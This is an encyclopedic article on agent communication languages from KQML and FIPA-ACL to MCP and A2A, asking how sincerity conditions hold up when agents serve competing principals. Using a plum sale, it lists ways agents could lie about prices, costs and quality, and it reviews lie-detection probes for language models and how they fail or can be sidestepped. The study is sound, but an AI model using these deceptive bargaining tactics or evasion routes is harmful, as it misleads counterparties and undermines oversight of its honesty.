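# Agent communication languages and interoperability protocols under conflicting interests

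## Agents, the people they serve, and the messages between them

An agent communication language (ACL) is a standard set of message types with defined meanings. Software agents from different makers use it to ask each other questions, share information and make deals. Work on such languages began around 1990. Interest returned after 2024, when companies started connecting agents based on large language models through two new standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). Early designers largely assumed that agents would cooperate, but many of today's agents act for owners who compete or bargain with each other. These agents can use a common language to send false statements as easily as true ones.

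*A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as an autonomous program that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal someone has set. *Agent Communication* (Chopra and Singh, 2011) emphasizes that no agent can directly control what another does, including which messages it sends. For example, an online auction would not be an auction if the auctioneer's software could make a bidder's software bid any amount. Autonomy in this sense does not depend on intelligence, so a crude program that bids from a list of maximum prices is as autonomous as one that reads its owner's mail to work out what to buy.

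An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents take their interests from their principals, so the interests at stake in an exchange are the principals'. A false message between two programs that run the same company's warehouse is a fault for an engineer to find, but a false message between agents of different principals may be what one of the principals wanted.

In an example from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002), a standards body, one agent invites another to submit a proposal to sell 50 boxes of plums. The message begins with its performative, the code that identifies what kind of act it is, in this case *cfp* for "call for proposals". The names of the sender and receiver follow, and then the content, which consists of an action (sell 50 boxes of plums) and a condition on it (any price below 10). Two more fields identify the formal language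 of the content and its ontology, the shared vocabulary that defines terms such as "plum" and "price". The reply has the performative *propose* and gives a price of 5. FIPA's library defines 22 performatives, including *inform*, *request*, *agree* and *refuse*, but an agent needs to implement only *not-understood* to comply with the standard.

Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999) point out in *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* that keeping the performative separate from the content lets software sort and deliver messages whose content it cannot read.

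A language defines what each message means. A protocol, as Chopra and Singh use the word, specifies which messages may pass between which roles, and usually in what order. For example, a seller makes an offer, and the buyer then accepts or rejects it. Computer scientists also use "protocol" more broadly, for all the rules by which programs connect. MCP and A2A are protocols in this broader sense. They include rules for message formats and for how one program finds another, but they have no list of performatives like FIPA's.

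The performative comes from speech act theory, which goes back to the philosopher John Austin's idea that to say something is to do something. A judge who declares a couple married thereby marries them. Austin argued that speakers could recast any utterance to name the act it performs, and Chopra and Singh give examples from business. "The shipment will arrive on Wednesday" becomes "I inform you that the shipment will arrive on Wednesday"; "send me the goods" becomes "I request that you send me the goods"; "I'll pay you $5" becomes "I promise that I'll pay you $5". Each kind of act has its own conditions. Someone who asserts a thing should believe it, someone who makes a request should want the thing done and think it possible, and someone who makes a promise should intend to keep it. Sadek, Bretier and Panaget, in *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, turned such conditions into rules for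 software. Under their rules, an agent may inform another of something only if it believes the thing, believes that the other does not, and intends the other to come to believe it. To request an action, it must believe that nothing on its own side prevents the action, believe that the receiver does not already intend it, and intend that the receiver carry it out. All of these conditions concern the sender's state of mind, which the receiver cannot see.

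### From KQML to A2A

The first widely used ACL came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA started around 1990. Dozens of researchers from universities and industry took part. Labrou and Finin write in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages* that the aim was to let systems such as databases and expert systems share what they held. The programme's language for this was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. In France, the telephone company France Télécom developed a language called Arcol as part of a system that conducted dialogues with people as well as programs. The company demonstrated the system with a spoken guide to telephone services. Sadek and colleagues submitted Arcol to FIPA. FIPA's own language, FIPA-ACL, appeared in its 1997 specifications and took much of its formal basis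 from Sadek's work. FIPA's library of performatives became a standard in December 2002.

These origins help explain why the early designers took cooperation for granted. Chopra and Singh observe that a caller who wants a train ticket gains nothing by lying to the booking system about the destination. Groups that share databases on a joint research project have no motive to deceive each other either. The designers then extended the assumption to agents in general, including agents that trade.

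Neither language saw much commercial use. Different implementations of KQML generally could not work together, and Labrou and colleagues noted in 1999 that both languages had developed apart from mainstream internet technology and that no internet standards organisation had them on its agenda. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) put more of the blame on the agents, which they say were too limited to do anything valuable enough to justify adopting a complicated standard.

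Language models removed much of that limitation, and new standards followed quickly. The AI company Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. Google launched A2A in April 2025 so one agent could hand work to another. Google gave A2A to the non-profit Linux Foundation in June 2025, and version 1.0 followed on 12 March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). On 17 August 2026 the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP.

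More than 150 organisations back A2A, and the announcement of the move, Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), notes that they include direct competitors. It also describes a payment extension from Google Cloud and PayPal, under which shopping agents and merchants' agents use A2A to handle product searches, prices and orders, so sales between programs with different owners are no longer only a textbook example.

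### Fifty boxes of plums

Suppose a buyer wants 50 boxes of sound plums and will pay up to 10 a box. Each box costs the seller 6. Neither agent knows the other side's figure, and only the seller knows how good the plums are. The cost and the hidden quality are additions to FIPA's example. At that example's price of 5, this seller would lose money. Any price between 6 and 10 leaves both principals better off. At a price of *p* a box, the buyer gains 50 × (10 − *p*) and the seller gains 50 × (*p* − 6). The two gains add up to 200 at any price, so the price only determines how the principals divide that total.

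The sale can fall through even though both sides would profit from it. One possible cause is miscoordination, in which the agents want compatible outcomes but do not align their actions. FIPA's own messages contain an ambiguity that could cause this. The English description is of selling "50 boxes of plums for $5", but the formal content only sets the price of "plum" to 5, which could mean the price of one box or of all fifty. The ontology is supposed to settle which is meant, but suppose it does not, and that the seller is willing to sell at 8 a box, or 400 for all fifty. In the table below, each cell gives the buyer's gain first and the seller's second.

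| | Seller's agent quotes per box | Seller's agent quotes for the lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent reads the price as per box** | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| **Buyer's agent reads the price as for the lot** | 0, 0 | 100, 100 |

The principals don't care which convention their agents use, as long as both agents use the same one. A message stating that prices are per box solves the problem, and the seller's agent has nothing to gain by lying about this. Chopra and Singh describe a subtler case. A shop that quotes a price is normally offering to sell at that price, whereas a stock quote only reports the last trade. Agents that disagree about what a quote means will fail in the same way as agents that disagree about whether a price is per box, and a standard with public definitions is a good remedy for both.

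Suppose the agents agree on every word but still have to settle the price. Their principals have a conflict of interest, meaning that they rank the possible outcomes differently. To keep the table small, each agent has only two options. It can hold out for a price that suits its principal (7 for the buyer, 9 for the seller), or it can give way. If both give way, they settle on 8.

| | Seller's agent gives way | Seller's agent holds out for 9 |
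|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent gives way** | 100, 100 | 50, 150 |
| **Buyer's agent holds out for 7** | 150, 50 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the buyer's agent announces that its principal will pay no more than 7. If the seller's agent believes this, it must choose between a gain of 50 and no sale, so it agrees to that price and the buyer gains 150. The buyer benefits from the announcement whether or not it is true. The seller's agent can work this out, so it has good reason to doubt the announcement. A more precise vocabulary would not help, because the seller's agent already understands the message.

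Real exchanges usually involve both problems, since agents need a common meaning for "price" before they can negotiate one. Both tables contain the outcome 0, 0, so someone who learns only that the talks broke down cannot tell whether the agents misunderstood each other or both held out too long.

The price limit is one of several things the two agents could misstate. To estimate the effect of a false ceiling or a false cost, suppose the agents set the price halfway between the buyer's stated ceiling and the seller's stated cost. If both figures are honest, the price is 8.

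| What the agent misstates | What its principal could gain |
|---|---|
| Buyer's ceiling, given as 8 instead of 10 | The price falls to 7, which saves 50 on the order |
| Buyer's alternatives, such as an invented offer from another grower | A lower price, if the seller fears losing the sale |
| Buyer's future orders | A bulk discount on a small purchase |
| Condition of the plums on arrival, as the buyer reports it | A refund for sound fruit |
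| Seller's cost, given as 9 instead of 6 | The price rises to 9.50, which adds 75 to the seller's gain |
| Seller's stock, or interest from other buyers | A quick sale at a higher price |
| Quality of the plums | The price of sound fruit for poor fruit |
| Seller's ability to deliver on time | An order that would otherwise go to a competitor |

FIPA's version of the exchange especially exposes the buyer's ceiling because the call for proposals itself contains the condition "below 10". A buyer's agent that fills in this condition truthfully reveals its limit before the bargaining begins. But if the buyer's agent understates the ceiling as 8 while the seller's agent claims a cost of 9, no price fits both claims, and the two principals miss a sale worth 200 to them together.

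Lying about the buyer's ceiling or the seller's cost moves money from one principal to the other, as long as the sale goes ahead. But a lie about quality can cause a sale that should not happen, because if poor plums are worth less than 6 a box to the buyer and the seller passes them off as sound, the buyer loses more than the seller gains. The buyer can at least open the boxes when they arrive, whereas it may never find out what the plums cost to grow, and the seller may never find out what the buyer would have paid.

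## How KQML and FIPA-ACL built sincerity into the meaning of a message

In both KQML and FIPA-ACL, an agent may assert something only if it believes it, a requirement known as the sincerity condition. A seller's agent violates this condition if it passes off bruised plums as sound, which it would most naturally do with a *tell* message in KQML or an *inform* message in FIPA-ACL. The condition determines what a receiver concludes from a message, whether or not the message is honest.

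### A KQML message, field by field

Labrou and colleagues give an example in which an agent named joe asks a server for the price of a share of IBM, and the server answers with a *tell*.

| Part | Value | Purpose | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performative | tell | Marks the message as an assertion | Message |
| Language | LPROLOG | Identifies the formal language of the content | Message |
| Ontology | NYSE-TICKS | Fixes what "price" and "IBM" refer to | Message |
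| Sender | stock-server | Names the agent making the assertion | Communication |
| Receiver | joe | Names the agent it is for | Communication |
| In-reply-to | ibm-stock | Repeats the label on joe's question, so that joe can match the answer to it | Communication |
| Content | (PRICE IBM 14) | The assertion itself | Content |

KQML software does not read a message's content, so it would transmit a price of 41 the same way as a price of 14.

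KQML's designers treated every program as a virtual knowledge base, a store of sentences that other agents could address whatever the program looked like inside. A *tell* reports that the content is in the sender's store, and an *insert* asks the receiver to add the content to its own. The draft standard, *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language* (Finin, Weber and colleagues, 1993), explained the performatives in English but left gaps. Sadek and colleagues repeat a complaint about *deny*: an agent that denies a *tell* could mean that it never sent the message or that it does not believe the content now.

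### The conditions on a *tell*

A formal account followed in 1994 from Labrou and Finin, in *A semantics approach for KQML*. They describe agents with four operators:

- *bel(A, P)* means that P is true for agent A, in the practical sense that A's program holds P or can derive it.
- *know(A, P)* means that A is aware of P.
- *want(A, P)* means that A desires P.
- *intend(A, P)* means that A has every intention of doing P.

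Only *bel* applies to sentences in an agent's own language, such as one stating a share price. The other three apply to statements about agents and events. The notation can therefore express that joe knows the server believes the price is 14, but not that joe knows the price is 14. Nothing in the notation refers to the actual price, so a server that honestly repeats an outdated figure satisfies every condition.

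A *tell* from A to B with content X has the following conditions, where Y is what B wanted to find out (whether A believes X).

| Condition | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition on the sender | bel(A, X) and know(A, want(B, know(B, Y))) | A believes X and knows that B wants an answer |
| Precondition on the receiver | intend(B, know(B, Y)) | B is trying to get an answer |
| Postcondition for the sender (optional) | know(A, know(B, bel(A, X))) | A knows that B knows that A believes X |
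| Postcondition for the receiver | know(B, bel(A, X)) | B knows that A believes X |
| Completion condition | know(B, bel(A, X)) | The *tell* has done its work once B knows that A believes X |

Labrou and Finin paraphrase the first precondition as "A does not lie". They took their general approach from the philosopher John Searle, who divided the force of a speech act into seven components, including its sincerity conditions. They set that component aside because they "assume that all agents are sincere to the best of their ability".

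After a completed *tell*, B can still disbelieve X, because B only has to know that A believes it. If A lied, however, there is no such belief for B to know about, and the table has no row for that case.

The preconditions also stop an agent from telling anyone something they have not asked about. A grower's agent could answer a question about its plums but could not advertise them. Labrou and colleagues revisited the definition in 1999 and suggested a second performative, *proactive-tell*, to allow unrequested messages. It drops every precondition about the receiver's interest and keeps the one about the sender's belief.

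Software can enforce some of these rules. In Labrou and Finin's design, a conversation module checks each message against the exchanges in progress. For example, a *tell* or a *deny* may follow the question *ask-if*. If a message fits no open conversation and cannot start a new one, the module rejects it with an error, which ensures that B did ask the question.

Whether A believes its answer depends on a separate handler function, which the application's programmer writes. The sample handler tries to prove the content of an *ask-if* from the agent's knowledge base, then replies with a *tell* if it succeeds and a *deny* if it fails. An agent with this handler cannot lie about its own knowledge base, because the result of the proof attempt determines the performative. But a programmer working for a plum seller could write a handler that replies with a *tell* whenever someone asks whether the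 fruit is sound, and the conversation module would allow it.

KQML can also be read as requiring no particular sincerity from its users, unlike Arcol, the French language behind FIPA-ACL. This reading and Labrou and Finin's apparently conflicting account can both be right because they describe different things. KQML as people used it was a message format with English explanations. According to Labrou and colleagues, it still had no specification approved by a standards body and no agreed formal meaning in 1999, so a programmer could adopt the format and ignore the 1994 preconditions. Labrou and Finin held that mental states are needed to understand the performatives but not to use them, so a database with no model of belief could still use KQML. Their account treats sincerity as an assumption about the agents communicating, not a requirement for using the language.

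In Arcol, an agent can perform an *inform* only if it believes what it is saying. France Télécom's software also ran on the logic that defined the language, so sincerity was built into how the program worked. Sadek and colleagues describe an inference engine that carries out the theory directly, and an agent built this way will plan an *inform* only when the theory allows it.

### *Inform* in FIPA-ACL

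FIPA took over Arcol's definition, with small changes. In FIPA's notation, agent *i* informing agent *j* of φ looks like this:

> ⟨*i*, inform(*j*, φ)⟩
>
> FP: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
>
> RE: Bⱼφ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *i*, *j* | The sender and the receiver |
| φ | Any proposition, such as "the plums are sound" |
| FP | The feasibility precondition, which must be true of the sender before it may perform the act |
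| RE | The rational effect, the result for which an agent chooses the act |
| Bᵢφ | *i* believes φ |
| Uⱼφ | *j* is uncertain about φ but thinks it more likely than not |
| Bifⱼφ | *j* believes either φ or its opposite |
| Uifⱼφ | *j* is uncertain but leans towards either φ or its opposite |
| ∧, ∨, ¬ | And, or, not |

So the seller's agent may inform the buyer's agent that the plums are sound if it believes they are and does not already think the buyer's agent has a view on the matter. It chooses this act to make the buyer's agent believe the plums are sound.

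The condition about the receiver's view mainly distinguishes similar performatives. If the sender thinks the receiver leans towards φ but is unsure, it should use *confirm*. If it wants to correct a false proposition that the receiver believes or leans towards, it should use *disconfirm*. The sender does not have to investigate what the receiver thinks. But *inform*, *confirm* and *disconfirm* all require the sender to believe what it asserts, so a dishonest agent gains nothing by switching between them.

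The sincerity condition also applies to the messages agents use to bargain, because FIPA defines them as abbreviations for *inform*, in one case combined with *disconfirm*. Each message asserts something about the sender's intentions or abilities that a common bargaining trick would make false.

| Performative | What the sender asserts | A trick that breaks the sincerity condition |
|---|---|---|
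| *propose* | Once you intend me to do this on these terms, I will intend to do it | Offering plums the seller does not plan to deliver |
| *agree* | I intend to do what you asked | Taking an order in order to keep it from a competitor |
| *accept-proposal* | I intend you to do this on these terms | Accepting an offer only to stop the seller looking for other buyers |
| *reject-proposal* | I do not intend you to do this on these terms, and the reason I give is true | Citing an invented offer from another grower |
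| *refuse* | I cannot do this, and the reason I give is true | Claiming that a sale at 7 is impossible when the plums cost 6 |

The sincerity requirement also applies to intermediaries. FIPA's *proxy* performative lets one agent ask another to pass on a message. In the version FIPA defines formally, a broker must itself believe that the plums are sound before it can pass the claim to a buyer. FIPA also sketches a weaker version, in which the broker reports only that the seller wants the buyer to have the information.

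### What a receiver may conclude

FIPA gives rules for the receiver as well as the sender. The most important here is Property 5, which entitles an agent that observes a message to believe that the preconditions that outlast its sending hold. For an observer *j* and an act *a*, the formula is Bⱼ(Done(*a*) ⇒ FP(*a*)), where Bⱼ means "*j* believes that", Done(*a*) means that *a* has just taken place, ⇒ means "implies", and FP(*a*) stands for those preconditions.

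Suppose the seller's agent *i* informs the buyer's agent *j* that the plums are sound, which we can call φ.

1. The buyer's agent receives the message, so it believes that an *inform* has taken place: Bⱼ Done(*a*).
2. By Property 5, it believes that if the *inform* took place, its preconditions hold: Bⱼ(Done(*a*) ⇒ FP(*a*)).
3. In FIPA's logic an agent believes whatever follows from its other beliefs, so it believes that the preconditions hold: Bⱼ FP(*a*).
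4. One of those preconditions is that the sender believes φ. The buyer's agent therefore believes that the seller's agent believes the plums are sound: BⱼBᵢφ.

Under Property 4, the buyer's agent should also believe that the seller's agent intends the rational effect, which is for the buyer's agent to believe φ. In Arcol, Sadek and colleagues went further and ruled out ulterior motives. An agent can intend a communicative act only for its rational effect. A buyer's agent that announces a ceiling to push the price down would violate this rule even if the ceiling were real.

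Now suppose the seller's agent sends the same message while believing the plums are bruised. The buyer's agent goes through the same four steps and falsely concludes that the seller's agent believes the plums are sound. It has followed the standard correctly, but it cannot look inside the seller's agent to check. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that critics call both early languages outdated for this reason.

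The buyer's agent would reach the same false conclusion even if, as a defender of the standard could argue, the seller's agent did not really perform an *inform* because it did not meet the preconditions. The buyer's agent would then be wrong at step 1, in believing that an *inform* took place, instead of at step 2.

In theory, the seller's agent could not have broken the condition by accident either, because FIPA's logic makes every agent perfectly accurate about its own beliefs and intentions. The agent can still have false beliefs about the plums. In a real program, a bug may cause an agent to send an *inform* that does not match its own records.

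The four steps do not lead the buyer's agent to conclude that the plums are sound. FIPA states that whether the receiver also believes φ depends on its "trust in the sincerity and reliability of the sender". This is an important limit on the harm a lie can do. If the buyer's agent knows that the seller's agent is often wrong about fruit, it can accept that the seller's agent believes the plums are sound and still want to open a box.

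Reliability fits the argument, because the receiver needs it to get from "the sender believes φ" to "φ". Sincerity fits less well, because a receiver that doubts the sender's sincerity has to doubt that the sender believes φ, and under Property 5 the receiver already believes that it does. The English text leaves room for doubt, since an agent that is entitled to a conclusion can decline to draw it. But FIPA presents the formula as valid, meaning that it holds for every agent in every situation, so the theory rules out an agent that withholds the belief. FIPA kept this formula from Arcol but softened the wording, which had been equally strict: an observer "has to come to believe" that the preconditions hold.

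Translating KQML into FIPA-ACL shows how close the two languages are on this point. Sadek and colleagues and Labrou and colleagues both translate a *tell* of φ as an *inform* whose content is "I believe φ". The rational effect of that message is that the receiver believes the sender believes φ. Under Property 5, every ordinary *inform* of φ already produces that belief at step 4. A *tell* has a weaker intended effect than an *inform*, but a lie in either language gives the receiver the same false belief, that the sender believes φ.

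In a footnote to the definitions of *confirm* and *disconfirm*, FIPA's Communicative Act Library acknowledges that an agent may sometimes have a reason to be insincere, such as a secret it has to keep, but it puts such cases "beyond the current scope of this specification". The footnote was already in the draft of October 2000 and remained when the library became a standard in December 2002.

An agent can keep a secret without lying by declining to answer. Under FIPA's rules for yes-or-no questions, an agent that does not want the other side to know the answer sends a *refuse*. But in doing so, it formally asserts that the action is not feasible. That suits an agent whose owner has forbidden it to answer, but is awkward for a seller's agent that could state its costs and would rather not.

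### The price limit in a call for proposals

The plum example opens with a *cfp*, which FIPA defines as a kind of question: for what value of *x* will you perform this action, given a condition on *x*? In the plum message, the question is "At what price below 10 will you sell 50 boxes?"

If 10 is the principal's true limit, asking the question reveals it. The table compares two prices. The first is 8, halfway between that limit and the seller's cost of 6. The second is the highest price the condition allows if prices are set in steps of 0.01.

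| Price per box | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8.00 | 50 × (10 − 8) = 100 | 50 × (8 − 6) = 100 |
| 9.99 | 50 × (10 − 9.99) = 0.50 | 50 × (9.99 − 6) = 199.50 |

The buyer still has a reason to accept 9.99, because 0.50 is better than nothing. If the seller's agent can make a single final offer, the disclosure costs the buyer 99.50 compared with the halfway price. The buyer would lose less if its agent sent the same call to several growers who had to compete, as in the Contract Net, a bidding procedure that FIPA also standardised.

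In FIPA's example, the seller's agent knows that any price below 10 is acceptable but asks for 5, and FIPA does not explain why. An agent that was cooperative or feared competitors might well name a modest price. A seller with no competitors, acting in its own principal's interest, would have asked for more.

The buyer's agent could have protected itself without breaking the sincerity condition. The preconditions of a *cfp* are that the sender does not know the answer to its question and does not believe that the receiver already intends to supply it. Neither concerns the sender's own limit, so an agent whose principal will pay 10 can ask for prices below 8, or leave out the ceiling, without asserting anything it disbelieves. If it asks for prices below 8, it may miss a seller who would have offered 8.50.

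The difficulty returns when the agents bargain. Suppose the seller's agent proposes a price of 9, and the buyer's agent would prefer to pay 7 but would accept 9 if it had to. To reject the offer, the buyer's agent must assert that it does not intend the sale to happen at 9. To make a counter-offer, it must attach a price of 7 to a purchase that it would still want at 9. FIPA's formula for intention ties the action and its condition together, so the agent has no simple way to express that it wants the plums and is only trying out this price.

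FIPA also noticed this. In a note under *accept-proposal*, marked for future extension, it remarked that negotiators "may not unequivocally intend their opening bids" and that an agent may bid one price but be prepared to accept another. The note remained in the 2002 standard, but the formal definition beside it does not account for such bids.

### Why the assumption made sense at the time

Labrou and Finin open their account of KQML with the example of a company that wants to schedule meetings. Employees keep calendars on their own computers, one database lists names and offices, and another lists conference rooms. The programs differ in language and structure but all serve the same employer, so a calendar that reported a busy hour as free would only cause a failed meeting.

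The performatives *insert* and *delete-all* show how much trust the designers assumed. *Delete-all* asks the receiver to remove from its knowledge base every sentence that matches a pattern. Sadek and colleagues point out that if an agent stores its reasoning rules there too, a broad enough pattern would erase everything it has. Within one company's programs this is a technical flaw to fix, but no sensible agent would obey such a message from a competitor. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) describes KQML as a language for agents that its designers viewed as homogeneous knowledge bases. In that setting, a request to add or delete a fact is routine maintenance.

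France Télécom built Arcol mainly for services in which one party's job is to answer the other's questions, so Sadek and colleagues proposed rules for helpfulness along with the language. The basic rule, the Minimal Cooperativeness Protocol, requires an agent to adopt another agent's intention as soon as it recognises that intention, unless it objects. Without such a rule, they argue, an agent could understand a question and still have no reason to answer it. FIPA's specification, by contrast, leaves the receiver free to ignore a request.

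Two optional protocols go further, and Sadek and colleagues illustrate them with a hotel booking. A traveller's software assistant asks a hotel's agent for a double room with a bathtub and satellite television for less than 300 francs. The hotel has no such room. If its agent says only that, the assistant may have to ask up to nine more questions about other combinations of bathroom and television. Under the Corrective-Answers Protocol, the hotel's agent also explains which parts of the request it cannot meet. It replies that no double room costs less than 300 francs and that none has both a bathtub and satellite television. The assistant can then work out the answers to its other questions. Sincerity makes this efficient because the assistant can rely on each answer and on everything that follows from it.

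Under the Suggestive-Answers Protocol, the hotel's agent also volunteers alternatives. In the example, it offers two double rooms at 450 francs, one with a bathtub and regular television and one with a shower and satellite television. It omits a third at 350 francs, which has a shared shower and no television, because the protocol selects rooms that meet as many of the traveller's wishes as possible. An agent whose only goal was to sell the more expensive rooms could send the same answer.

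## Checking whether an agent keeps to the language: hidden beliefs and public commitments

A rule that senders must believe what they assert protects a receiver only if someone can find out who breaks it. A short program can check a message's form, such as whether an *inform* names a sender and a receiver and has grammatical content. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, calls this part trivial and sets out the harder problem of conformance testing, which is to determine whether a given agent's program respects a language's defined meaning whenever it communicates in that language.

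FIPA's definition of *inform* requires the sender to believe the content, and Wooldridge treats this requirement as a specification for the sender's program. The tester has to prove that the program never violates it. That requires a rule for identifying which program states count as beliefs, and FIPA's logic provides none. Wooldridge concludes that nobody understood how to attribute FIPA-style mental states to programs, so nobody could verify that a program met the standard.

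Suppose a tester inspects the seller's agent's program and finds a list labelled *beliefs* with the entry "plums sound". The program might never use that list when deciding what to ship or charge. Another grower's program might have no such list and still grade and sell fruit competently. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1999), argues that even someone who knows every detail of an agent's construction cannot determine a unique set of beliefs for it. A designer could therefore declare that a program believes whatever it asserts, and no test would prove the designer wrong.

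Toolmakers did not try to solve the problem. For example, JADE, a Java framework for building agents, offers FIPA's message types but does not implement their formal meaning. Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2011), in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, suspect that definitions based on mental states were too hard to implement.

### Knowledge grounded in program states

Wooldridge's repair replaces belief with a kind of knowledge that has a definition for any program. The definition comes from the theory of distributed computing. A program's local state consists of the point it has reached in its code and the current values of its variables. Program *i* knows φ at a given moment if φ is true at every moment of the run when *i* has that same local state:

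> Kᵢφ is true at time *u* if and only if φ is true at every time *v* with sᵢ(*v*) = sᵢ(*u*)

Here Kᵢφ means "*i* knows φ", and sᵢ(*u*) is the local state of *i* at time *u*. A program always knows the values of its own variables, because they are part of its local state, but it knows about the outside world only as far as those variables track it.

Suppose the seller's agent has a variable *grade* and, whenever *grade* is 1, tells buyers that the plums are sound. The tester must show that the claim is true whenever the agent makes it, in every run the system allows. If a worker could enter 1 for bruised fruit, the agent would assert something false in some run. An agent cannot know something false, so the program would fail the test, even if the worker had made an honest mistake. The agent would still comply with FIPA's *inform*, which requires only belief.

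Wooldridge builds a small language on this definition, as a demonstration and not as a rival standard. It has four performatives.

| Performative | What must be true of the sender |
|---|---|
| *inform* φ | It knows φ |
| *ask-whether* φ | It knows neither φ nor the opposite of φ |
| *commit* to an action before φ | It knows that it will perform the action before φ becomes true |
| *refrain* from an action until φ | It knows that it will not perform the action until φ becomes true |

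The condition on *commit* is strict. A seller's agent that depends on a lorry does not know that the plums will arrive, so under this condition it could not commit to delivering them.

The paper's worked example is an eight-line program with one variable, *x*:

1. The program sets *x* to 5.
2. The next line is a test that jumps ahead if *x* is 5. It jumps over a line that would inform another agent that *x* is not 5.
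3. The program promises not to announce that *x* is greater than 6 until *x* equals 7.
4. It adds 1 to *x* repeatedly until *x* exceeds 6.
5. It informs the other agent that *x* is greater than 6. At this point *x* is 7, so the statement is true and the program has kept its promise.

The program contains a line that would tell a lie, but it never runs that line. An observer who saw only its messages would see a promise and a true statement, and would see the same two messages today from a program that will run the false line tomorrow. To prove that the program conforms, Wooldridge derives from its text a set of formulas that describe everything it can do, then shows that the rules for the four performatives follow from those formulas.

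Huget and Wooldridge (2004) show how to automate this work with a model checker, a tool that verifies whether a system with finitely many states meets a specification. They use a variation of MABLE, a language for programming agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Model checking removes much of the labour, but it still requires the agent's program or a faithful model of it.

That requirement makes the test unworkable between rivals. The buyer's program contains the rule that makes it accept any price up to 10, so a seller who read the program would learn the ceiling. Wooldridge's method needs the programs of all the agents in the system, so the seller would have to disclose its code too. The two principals could show their programs to an auditor they both trust, but they would then need assurance that the agents trade using the programs the auditor read.

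### Looking for lies inside a language model

An agent based on a language model makes decisions with billions of numerical weights, and no line of its code corresponds to "the plums are sound". As a workable substitute for the model's belief, researchers use the answer it gives when nobody tells it to deceive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a collection of replies called Liars' Bench, in which a reply is a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. For the plum sale, a tester could give the seller's model the same warehouse records without the instructions to sell, then ask whether the plums are sound.

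Most lie detectors are designed to recognise such replies without running this comparison each time. Many are probes, small classifiers that take as input the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The probes in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* use the question and the reply, and at higher levels of access they also use activations, averaged over the reply and compressed to 256 numbers. Other detectors use less information.

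| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Ask the model whether its answer was correct | A chance to question the model without its owner's instructions |
| Have a second model judge its reasoning | The reasoning the model writes before it answers |
| Ask unrelated follow-up questions | The probabilities the model gives to possible answers |
| Train a probe | The model's activations, with examples of its honest and dishonest replies |

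*Did you lie?* (2026) compares a judge of written reasoning, a classifier based on unrelated questions, and two probes. All four methods perform better on more capable models, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between capability and performance. This is encouraging for checking the agents that companies are likely to use in trade.

However, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail on kinds of lie they were not built for, especially when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie. A false claim about plums the buyer has not seen is such a lie. Simple probes can also fail when a statement changes from affirmative to negative, so a probe that works on "the plums are sound" might not work on "the plums are not bruised".

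*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on models role-playing characters whose statements contradict the facts, and reports failures. This is a problem for commerce because a seller may well tell its agent to play an enthusiastic salesman. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes mixed results from comparisons of probes with monitors that only read a model's text. Probes did as well as the monitors or better at detecting lies told in response to unsafe requests, but were ineffective in one test on a model with a hidden goal. The paper's own probes, trained on a wider range of falsehoods, detected sabotage effectively and caught deception that the models did not put into words.

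Even a very good probe would need access that a rival has no reason to give. In *Did you lie?*, the researchers trained three of the four detectors separately for each model, including each specially trained variant, so a buyer might need a new detector for a seller's customised model. The buyer's agent normally receives only the seller's messages, but it could still use the simplest method and ask whether the last answer was true. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests this approach by asking models whether their own replies are factually correct. The researchers in that study control what the model reads, but in a sale the seller does, so it can also tell its agent how to answer the buyer's question.

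The seller could agree to let an outside inspector run a probe on its agent. But it could defeat the inspection by falsely entering "sound" in the records the agent works from. The agent would then repeat the claim in good faith, and even a perfect lie detector would find no lie.

### A message as a public commitment

Singh proposes defining the meaning of a message as the commitment it creates, which anyone who sees the message can work out without knowing the sender's internal state. At an auction, raising a hand counts as a bid whether or not the bidder meant to make one. Clicking "submit" in an online shop authorises a charge whatever the customer was thinking.

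A commitment has four parts:

> C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition becomes true. An offer to sell the plums at 8 a box might create C(seller, buyer, buyer accepts, 50 boxes arrive). When there is nothing left to wait for, the condition is written as "true". Singh's version also names the group within which the commitment exists, such as a marketplace and its members.

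Yolum and Singh (2002), in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, define six operations on commitments.

| Operation | Who performs it | Effect | In the plum sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Debtor | The commitment begins | The seller offers to deliver |
| Discharge | Debtor | The commitment ends because the result has come about | The seller delivers |
| Cancel | Debtor | The commitment ends, usually with another in its place | The seller withdraws and offers pears |
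| Release | Creditor | The debtor no longer owes the result | The buyer tells the seller not to bother |
| Delegate | Debtor | Another agent becomes the debtor | A neighbouring grower takes over the delivery |
| Assign | Creditor | Another agent becomes the creditor | The buyer tells the seller to deliver to a jam factory |

Additional rules define how commitments change as events occur. When the condition comes true, the debtor owes the result outright. When the result comes about, the commitment ends, even if the condition never came true.

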